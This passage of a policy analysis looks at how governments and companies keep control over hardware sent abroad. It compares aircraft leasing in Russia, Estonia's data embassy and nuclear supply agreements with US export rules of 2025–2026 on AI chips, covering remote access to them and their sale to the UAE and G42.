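The lessors claimed on their insurance for the lost aircraft. The summary of the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) describes six cases covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. The lessors had "all risks" and "war risks" cover from different insurers. The "all risks" insurers would have to pay if the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the aircraft, and the "war risks" insurers would have to pay if the Russian government had caused the loss.

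In June 2025 Butcher ruled that the war-risks insurers were liable. He dated the loss to 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect, because that was when it became more likely than not that the lessors had lost possession for good. He found that no airline had clearly decided before then to keep its aircraft permanently. AerCap's award was about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025).

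The lessors lost their aircraft because Russia changed its law, and the leases bound the airlines but not the state. An airline that wanted to honour its contract would have had to break Russian law. Leases on AI hardware would have the same weakness. If a government banned the export of servers, an honest data-centre company in that country would also have to choose between its contract and the law.

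The ruling may change on appeal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026) reports that the war-risks insurers have challenged both the judge's test for loss and the date he chose. A later article by AerCap's lawyers, Mondaq's *Double Trouble?*, describes the case as awaiting a hearing in the Court of Appeal.

Lessors also have claims under insurance that the airlines bought, where privity is again an issue. The airlines insured with Russian companies, which passed much of the risk to reinsurers in London and elsewhere. "Cut-through" clauses in the reinsurance contracts were meant to let a lessor claim directly from a reinsurer. In a trial that opened in autumn 2026, the reinsurers planned to argue that Russian law prevents such direct claims, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. Some leases also let the airline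 use a standard insurance form that excludes cover for the airline's own refusal to return the aircraft, one of the events a lessor most needs to insure against.

Insurance can fully compensate a lessor for a missing machine, but it doesn't help a shipper who is worried about how the machine is used, because someone else can keep running it after the insurer pays.

Russia in 2022 was an extreme case and doesn't show that leases fail in ordinary times. When a lessee stops paying, a local court may well order it to return the goods. But a shipper of AI hardware is especially likely to want its machines back during a similar crisis, such as when its own government has just imposed sanctions on the host country. The aircraft lessors had no effective response inside Russia, even though they had clear legal authority and flight tracking gave them better evidence of location than most chip owners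 have.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia dealt with the problem of the host state by getting promises from Luxembourg itself in a treaty of June 2017. The text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the treaty in Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg provides a room in working order for Estonia's servers, charges Estonia for it, and must let Estonia's authorised representative in.

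Luxembourg has promised to treat the premises as inviolable, so nobody may search, requisition or seize them, and no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate protective measures. The equipment is also immune from legal process, so a creditor of the Estonian state couldn't have a Luxembourg court seize the servers to pay a debt. A private company that hosts its machines abroad normally has no such protection.

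The site is usually called a "data embassy", but Luxembourg's government explained in the bill that it isn't legally an embassy and that the agreement gives no immunity to individuals. The police can't enter the server room without approval, but they could presumably arrest a technician outside it. International and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg law as a supplement where applicable. Officials have sometimes overstated the comparison with an embassy. Estonia's chief information officer, for example, told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

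Estonia wanted a special agreement because it wasn't clear that the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, would cover a rack of servers. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to test this in court.

The treaty also entitles Estonia to encrypt its official communications, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Estonia controls both encryption and access management. Luxembourg's government owns the data centre, but Estonia's Information System Authority is responsible for the data embassy's security, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. If Luxembourg officials broke in, they would have no passwords for the machines and, if Estonia had encrypted the disks properly, they couldn't read the records.

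Estonia still depends on its host for the building, power and physical protection. If Luxembourg failed to provide them, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. But each government has two months to appoint its arbitrator, and the servers might be off during that time. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative. If nobody can identify such a representative, as might happen if another country occupied Estonia, the treaty requires Luxembourg to protect the servers as it protects its own archives.

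These terms suit backups. e-Estonia (2020) lists the contents as copies of ten datasets, including the population and land registries. If the power failed in Luxembourg, Estonia would lose access to the copies but still have the originals at home, whereas a company training an AI model there would have to stop work at once. Encryption would also protect the company's data less fully than it would protect backups, because processors normally have to decrypt data to compute with it.

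The treaty also makes oversight hard for Luxembourg. Estonia must not use the premises in a way incompatible with the agreement's purpose, but Luxembourg can't enter to check or read encrypted messages. It has authority and can respond by giving notice, but it has almost no evidence of how Estonia uses the premises. Luxembourg can probably accept this because a friendly government's backup records pose little danger. A country that hosted a large foreign AI cluster might reasonably ask for more information.

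### Functions a state should not delegate

The Tony Blair Institute uses the Estonian example in its advice to governments that want to run systems abroad, including AI systems that they can't afford to build at home. It recommends that each government decide in advance which control functions it will never delegate to a host state or a technology company. It names five, which in practice would mean something like this:

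- cryptographic controls, meaning possession of the keys that unlock data;
- identity governance, or deciding which people and devices count as authorised users;
- access management, which covers what each user may do and who can withdraw that permission;
- auditability, so that the government can examine who did what;
- core decision-making rules, such as who may activate a backup system in a crisis.

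None of these requires the government to own the machines or the building. The aircraft lessors were in nearly the opposite position, because they owned the aircraft but had no part in operating them. A private shipper could use the same list. For example, it might sell a company the servers for a data centre but keep the right to approve administrator accounts and hold one of the two keys needed to create a new one.

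The list protects systems and data from the host, but a shipper of AI hardware also worries about losing the computing power. A host that seized Estonia's servers might be unable to read the disks, but it could perhaps erase them, install its own software and use the machines. The host would gain little from backup servers, but it might want a hall of AI chips for their computing power. Keeping the keys would protect against that only if the chips couldn't run without them.

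The Tony Blair Institute is cautious about extending the model. It distinguishes four levels of ambition: storing backups, restoring systems from abroad, running public services from abroad, and using foreign computing power for work a state can't do at home. It considers only the first relatively well established. At the highest level, a promise from the host government may not be enough, because the guest state also depends on technology companies that could face an embargo or give scarce computing power to someone else. The institute wants governments to trace these dependencies down to the channels that deliver software updates, make sure they can switch providers, and rehearse for sanctions and armed conflict.

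It also points out that diplomats have established responses to an attack on an embassy but not to the failure of a server abroad. If Estonia's servers in Luxembourg lost power during a quarrel between the two countries, Estonia would first have to work out whether somebody had done it on purpose, and Luxembourg would have most of the evidence.

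## Export rules that follow the hardware

Export law, unlike a contract, can bind a later owner who never agreed to any terms. The United States claims authority over certain goods wherever they are, so its licence requirements can apply to someone who has never dealt with an American company.

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Suppose again that a Malaysian data centre buys 100 servers and resells them to a company in Jakarta. Under US law, that sale is a re-export. A resale to a company in Penang, also in Malaysia, would be an in-country transfer. In either case, the Malaysian company may need the US government's permission, even though both the buyer and the seller are in Asia. The next owner may also need permission to resell the servers.

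Most of the chips come from a foundry in Taiwan, so the United States bases its claim to control them partly on the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods because they were produced with American technology or software. The National Law Review (2026) explains that an advanced chip covered by this rule stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a board or a server.

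BIS can also change its terms after a sale without the buyer's agreement, which a seller would need to add a new condition. It can publish a rule and apply it to machines that have been running for two years.

But export law has less direct force in the recipient's country than a contract does. A seller can usually sue its buyer in a Malaysian court, for example, but that court wouldn't normally collect an American fine, and American officials need Malaysia's consent to inspect a building there. A recipient that needs no more American goods may therefore have little reason to comply.

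### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, and the public can comment until mid-January 2027. As of early December, BIS doesn't appear to have amended it.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer in-country advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, when all of the following are true:

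1. The goods are going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. That data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
3. The access is to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. That group is a list of roughly two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.
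4. The party sending or transferring the goods knows this.

The third condition depends on where a company is headquartered, not on anyone's nationality. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad advises in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that a Chinese founder, Chinese staff or a minority Chinese shareholder isn't enough to bring a company under the rule. A Chinese company can still be covered if it registers in Singapore.

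The words "or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies this wording to a customer outside the restricted group that trains models for a company in the group, takes part in training them, or provides models to that company. The last condition, read literally, would cover a French developer that rents 800 H100s in Norway and supplies a finished model to a Chinese retailer.

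Section 744.24 doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. As the National Law Review points out, the rule by its terms doesn't apply to renting computing power from those data centres. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Norway only from an operator with a licence could rent the same kind of chips in Virginia without triggering this section.

### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

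An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The licence requirement begins when a tenant has access to 758 H100s, because 757 total 11,984,824 TPP and 758 total 12,000,656. In whole eight-chip servers, the requirement begins at 95. The National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
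|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

By industry standards, 95 H100 servers are a small amount of hardware. At about 10 kilowatts each, they draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. BIS guidance from May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. Someone watching a 100-megawatt site from outside would not be able to notice a tenant of this size.

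The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides to restricted companies, whatever the size of the shipment. If a site already provides 13 million TPP to Chinese companies, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send it one more server.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold also does not depend on how long a tenant rents the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold, while another that rented 800 for a week would exceed it, even though the first company would get about 45 times as much computing done.

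It is less clear whose access to add up. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. AnJie Broad considers it unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers combined. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a combined total. But Katten, also a law firm, advises operators in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) to track the total for each customer group. A cautious operator would track both the total for each group and the combined total.

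Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant across several buildings. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which are separate sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A tenant with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Batam counts as having 800 if it can run them as one pool. Common ownership alone doesn't link two sites, according to AnJie Broad, so an operator has to check how its network works.

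### What an exporter has to know

An exporter can't protect itself simply by not finding out. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. AnJie Broad adds that BIS may infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

The new rule goes further by specifying what exporters should ask. Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 50 servers from a distributor. The distributor should obtain information about the checks the data centre makes on its own customers, and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks should cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland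 & Knight think the reference to control may widen the definition of an ultimate parent, which could cover a Singapore company whose Chinese investor holds a minority of the shares but chooses the management.

If the Norwegian data centre replies that its customer list is confidential, the distributor is presumed to know of a prohibited use. It must then resolve the doubt before shipping, or apply for a licence. Withholding the list therefore makes the goods harder to get. This gives an operator with nothing to hide a reason to disclose its customers, though it may resent showing them to a supplier that also sells to its competitors.

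The law firms expect these questions to end up in private contracts. Katten recommend that data-centre owners forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers, suspend them and end their contracts. They also advise lenders to cover the same issues in their loan terms. A customer that would otherwise refuse such clauses may accept them if every owner of a data centre with Nvidia chips has to ask for them. Export law can therefore secure some of the promises that a seller couldn't get by itself, and the data-centre owner can enforce them in local courts.

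### A transfer in which no chip moves

A Malaysian operator has been renting 100 eight-chip H100 servers to banks and hospitals in the region. In March it ends those contracts and gives all 100 servers to a company from Shenzhen, without moving them from their racks.

The Shenzhen company now has access to about 12.7 million TPP (800 × 15,832). Because this change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, the operator should have obtained a licence first. WilmerHale explain that the licence requirement applies to whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

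Now suppose the operator keeps ten servers for its old customers and rents the other 90 to the Shenzhen company. Those 90 servers total about 11.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold in section 744.24. But the Shenzhen company uses 90% of the data centre's capacity, which raises a problem under an older provision, section 744.23. Since 2023, that section has required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in the restricted group. BIS now reads that phrase to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

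The two provisions apply to different customers. In a data centre with 100 H100s, a Chinese company renting 60 has well under 12 million TPP but more than 50% of the capacity. In one with 10,000, a Chinese company renting 1,000 has a tenth of the capacity, but its 15.8 million TPP triggers section 744.24. An operator has to check every large tenant against both provisions.

The rules still apply when the server is assembled abroad. The *de minimis* exemption normally excludes some foreign-made products from the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that a company that knows of a prohibited data-centre use can't apply this exemption to the advanced chips in a server it re-exports or transfers.

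### Notices, recommender systems and existing tenants

Many shipments will still need no licence, because the data centre has no large tenant from a restricted country when it takes delivery. For these, whoever sends or transfers the goods must give the recipient a notice and keep a record of it. According to Legal 500, the notice must explain that using the goods to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies requires BIS authorisation, and that whoever starts using them this way must obtain that authorisation and follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

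Each later seller must also give the notice. An owner reselling to a dubious buyer might leave it out, as it might a contractual promise, but that does less harm because the law applies to the buyer anyway. The notice also makes it hard for a recipient that changes tenants to claim it didn't know the rules.

The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content to users. For example, an online retailer from China may rent a large cluster in Thailand to decide which shoes to show its customers, if it uses the computing power for nothing else. The system may not generate text, images, software or other new content, or include a model that does. Someone must also send BIS a report with the restricted company's name, the TPP provided and the checks made.

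Operators can't yet rely on this exception with much confidence. Katten point out that the rule itself exempts operators serving recommender systems, but BIS's introduction to it allows them to continue for only 90 days without a licence. The exception is also hard to police, since the same chips can be switched from recommending products to training a language model.

The 90 days come from the rule's treatment of existing tenants. A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. AnJie Broad warn that applying by then isn't enough, so an operator could apply promptly and still have to disconnect its tenant if BIS is slow to decide.

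WilmerHale finds two gaps in this requirement. BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. It also doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. In a dispute, an operator that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2024 could use the second gap to argue that it has made no transfer, because it exports nothing and changes nothing on the ninety-first day.

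### Five countries where every shipment needs a licence

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips and servers sent to or within Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement has no 12 million threshold and applies regardless of who the tenants are. The sale of 100 servers from Malaysia to Jakarta would therefore need a licence even if the buyer rented them only to Indonesian hospitals.

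BIS decides each application individually. It considers how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on its government's actions, which gives local companies a reason to lobby the government to cooperate. The US government can add other countries. Holland & Knight describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for transactions among approved entities.

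Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country licence if the exporter reports to BIS every month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These details would help BIS work out how much computing power American companies have in Malaysia. But the National Law Review's list of required contents doesn't include serial numbers, so the reports may not help an inspector tell whether a particular server is still where the exporter sent it.

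An American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence under section 744.24 before renting 758 H100s to a Chinese customer. If the company sold its Malaysian subsidiary to a local firm, the five-country exclusion would no longer cover the subsidiary's later deliveries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally ended an earlier, broader attempt to control computing power abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it five days before leaving office. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world except 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and would have capped how much many other countries could receive.

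Mondaq reports that the older rule also let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the present threshold. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the older one applied to chips delivered to a buyer and the present one applies to computing power that restricted companies can use.

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with rented computing power by putting export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. It presumed that certain rentals to Chinese developers would lead to an unauthorised export of weights, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The 2026 rule drops the control on weights and attaches the restriction to the hardware.

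Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that week the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. BIS acknowledged in November 2026 that nobody had ever enforced it.

### Did BIS already have this power?

BIS maintains in its introduction to the November rule that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments in which the Chinese company is the recipient or end user. On this reading, operators may have been breaking the law for three years. BIS encourages those that did to report themselves.

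BIS's own record makes it hard to accept that the words "for an entity" prohibit renting computing power to China. BIS had advised that computing services were outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023, the month it adopted the words "for an entity", it also expressed concern that China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls. Mondaq quotes it as still evaluating "how it may approach this through a regulatory response", which suggests it did not think it had just prohibited the practice.

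The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to chips over a network. WilmerHale reports that BIS advocated the bill's passage, apparently because it believed the statute had to change first. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports don't apply to remote access, according to the news aggregator Head Topics. Congress still hadn't passed the bill when BIS issued its rule.

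BIS has a reasonable reply, at least for the future. The rule requires permission to send or transfer a chip, which export law ordinarily covers, and the tenant's identity only determines whether permission is needed. BIS has long made licences depend on end use. The advice about computing services could remain true of the service even if the machine providing it needs a licence. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls."

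This reply is strongest for new shipments. If a distributor knows that the servers it is about to export will serve a Chinese company, BIS can probably demand a licence without Congress. The case is harder when an operator changes tenants, because BIS has to treat the new rental contract as a transfer even though the hardware does not move. The reply is weakest for rentals from before November 2026, because operators then had little warning of how BIS would read "for an entity".

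BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed that it be issued. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The rule's origin doesn't make it invalid, but it leaves some doubt about whether BIS's own officials have changed their minds about the law.

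A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, and a company that depends on BIS for licences may not want to sue it.

Congress could give BIS clear authority over future remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act. On 12 November 2026, the chairmen of three House committees called for the act to go into the annual defence bill along with three others, including the Chip Security Act on chip tracking, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Passing the Remote Access Security Act might also help an operator accused over a rental in 2024, who could argue that Congress would not have needed to create the power if BIS already had it.

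### What BIS learns only from companies

Even with undisputed authority, BIS would depend on companies for most of its routine information about tenants. Tenants give information to the operator, which passes some of it to the exporter, and the exporter keeps it in case BIS asks.

The presumption against silent data centres doesn't solve this problem. It penalises an operator that refuses to answer, but one that sends a plausible false list can still get its servers unless the exporter notices something wrong. An honest operator may also pass on false information without knowing it. If a Singapore company conceals that it is training a model for a firm in Shanghai, the operator's records could be wrong even though they are complete and up to date.

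Changes after delivery are particularly easy to miss. An exporter has to ask about customers when it makes a sale, so a data centre that has bought all the chips it wants may not hear from its supplier again. If it then takes on a large Chinese tenant, the rule requires it to apply for a licence, but BIS may learn of the change only if the operator applies or someone else reports it. The National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would reveal a change of use after delivery. If a supplier has no access to the operator's logs, its procedures often will not reveal such a change.

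BIS also relies on companies to report their own past violations. An operator that rented most of a small data centre to a Chinese company in 2024 can disclose it and hope for lenient treatment. But it would be confessing to an offence that it may believe didn't exist, based on an interpretation that a court might reject. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer first. Some operators will probably wait to see whether BIS finds them.

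## Supply agreements with the Gulf states

A government that ships sensitive hardware can also ask the recipient's government for promises. The supplier's export law has limited force abroad, but the recipient's government can use its own police, courts and border guards to enforce what it promised. Nuclear suppliers have relied on such promises since the 1950s, and one early promise failed because the parties had not defined "peaceful".

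### Consent rights over nuclear supplies

American companies generally can't export a reactor or its fuel until the United States and the buyer's government have a "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Under the agreement, the recipient needs US consent to transfer what it receives to another country or an unauthorised person. It also needs consent to reprocess used fuel, a chemical treatment that separates out plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. These consent rights also cover plutonium that forms inside the reactor, even though the United States never shipped it.

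A recipient without nuclear weapons must also accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. If it explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the supplies back. Congress made these terms standard in 1978, four years after a vaguer promise failed to prevent India from testing a nuclear device.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. India promised to use the supplies only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't define "peaceful" or give inspectors regular access. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel at its own plant, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise.

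This reading had some basis at the time, since both superpowers had programmes for using nuclear explosions in engineering, for example to dig canals. The United States had told India in 1970 that it would consider such a test a breach, and Canada had warned in 1971 that it would reconsider its cooperation. But India had the reactor, the plutonium and its own interpretation of the promise, so the suppliers' objections didn't stop it. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, but the reactor ran until 2010.

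Later US agreements ban nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further in its 2009 123 agreement by giving up reprocessing and uranium enrichment on its territory. This promise is easier to check than "peaceful use" because an enrichment plant would breach it regardless of anyone's intentions.

Such a term is harder to write for AI chips, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change, while a reprocessing plant is a separate, specialised building. A chip agreement could still copy the nuclear practice of naming the acts that need consent and the party that inspects.

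### Microsoft's 2024 arrangement with G42

The American terms for the UAE have mostly concerned G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. US lawmakers had questioned G42's dealings with China, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company cut its ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

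The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in close consultation with the two governments (Microsoft, 2024). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the agreement's subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and describes its standards as binding. The companies don't appear to have published the full text.

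Microsoft would therefore be the natural party to complain if G42 broke the agreement. It has the staff and technical knowledge to notice a breach, but it would be accusing a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion. The US government's direct authority came from outside the agreement, mainly from the licences that Microsoft and G42 needed to bring in chips.

Microsoft operates its own data centres in the UAE and controls the chips in them. It was one of the few companies to get licences to export chips to the UAE under the Biden administration, which it attributes largely to its work on cybersecurity and national security conditions. It received more licences in September 2025, under safeguards it called "stringent", according to Fortune (2025). US law keeps individual export licences confidential, so outsiders know their conditions mainly from what the government and the companies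 choose to disclose.

Even the number of chips is easy to misread. Fortune reported that the September licences allowed Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 chips. But Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying "the equivalent of 60,400 additional A100 chips". The A100 is an Nvidia chip from 2020 with a TPP of 4,992, and the licences covered far faster ones. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the calculation is:

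60,400 × 4,992 ≈ 302 million TPP

302 million ÷ 54,000 ≈ 5,600 Nvidia B300s

An inspector who expected 60,000 chips and found 5,600 might suspect a theft when nothing was missing.

### The May 2025 accord

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. It included a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Press reports based on unnamed sources gave a ceiling of 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would get 100,000 and American companies the rest. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in a policy memo that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips, so the ceiling would allow about one gigawatt of new capacity a year.

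The 80% share for American companies was a form of control. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. In the campus's first big project, Stargate UAE, G42 builds the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. This arrangement lets an Emirati company own the building while American companies control the accounts.

The governments published few of the conditions. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of US technology. It also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States, which is easier to verify but does not affect who uses the chips. The governments did not publicly announce an inspection schedule or name an independent inspector.

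The accord also didn't replace export licences, and few chips moved at first. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor. G42 was unlikely to be satisfied with only hosting chips for those companies. CSIS, another Washington think tank, found in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* that G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for.

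### The November 2025 licences

A month later, the US Commerce Department changed course and approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The two companies could now own and operate the chips themselves. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

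The department didn't publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute supported the approvals but asked the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre companies would know what to build. There is good reason to keep some security details secret, since they could help someone get around the safeguards, but this hardly applies to how often a company must report or whether an outsider checks its reports. Without such facts, nobody outside the negotiations can judge whether the requirements were rigorous.

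G42 says it keeps its chips in a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and equipment. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release published by AAP, describes this environment as approved under BIS guidelines. Semafor reports that these data centres keep the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, don't employ Chinese nationals, and screen customers, workers and visitors. G42 also says it can spot changes in computing load that suggest a customer is building a very large model.

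In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to continuously verify where its American chips were and who controlled them, and to use cryptography to track how much computing its customers did. US officials would see the results in a shared "common operating picture". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a House committee that this could give American policymakers "total transparency". Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot.

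G42's announcement described a voluntary plan, so Washington would receive evidence only for as long as G42 wanted to provide it. By July 2026, *Verifying the Stack* (2026), from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, already described G42 as operating under the new framework. But its authors disclose that they helped design the Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm.

Saudi Arabia provides a better example of an outside check, at the research university KAUST rather than at Humain. KAUST owns a large AI supercomputer and runs it under a US export licence. The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the third-party security consultant for the machine. A university committee that has evaluated projects since 2009 now also screens them for forbidden end uses, and users get permission for a particular project instead of a general account.

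As with nuclear supply, someone other than the recipient does the checking. But the International Atomic Energy Agency answers to its member states, while the checker here, Alvarez & Marsal, is a private firm that could win more work if governments made such checks compulsory. The firm acknowledges this interest and treats accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability as open questions. It also concedes that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licence conditions.

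### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous export terms. It kept the licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips there but exempted a list of approved recipients. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of the rule, gives these terms:

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for advanced chips? | Stated expiry |
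|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense | No | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

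The exemption covers chips that G42 owns and runs itself as well as chips in American-run data centres. The rule attaches no security or reporting conditions to it. Companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it eased the controls because of the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war against Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

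Saudi Arabia's position didn't change. Humain still needs licences, so the unpublished conditions of November 2025 presumably still apply to it.

#### Duties that survive

Covington, a law firm, explains that approved recipients remain subject to the EAR's rules on forbidden end uses and end users, including those on chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morgan Lewis adds that it is still illegal to help someone break the rules, or to deal in goods while knowing of a violation. Exporters must keep records of their shipments for five years.

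The November 2026 rule on remote access is in the same part of the EAR, so approval under the July rule shouldn't exempt G42 from the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. This partly addresses a criticism from July, when Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warned that limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres had disappeared, because they had been conditions of licences that no longer applied. The November rule restores a limit, but a general threshold is probably looser than whatever BIS negotiated with G42.

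The old licence conditions may have lapsed even for chips that G42 already had. Under the EAR, a licence's conditions generally stop binding the exporter and the recipient once the same goods could be exported without one. G42's Regulated Technology Environment would then have changed from a legal obligation into company policy. The 2024 agreement with Microsoft presumably still binds G42, but the US government isn't a party to it.

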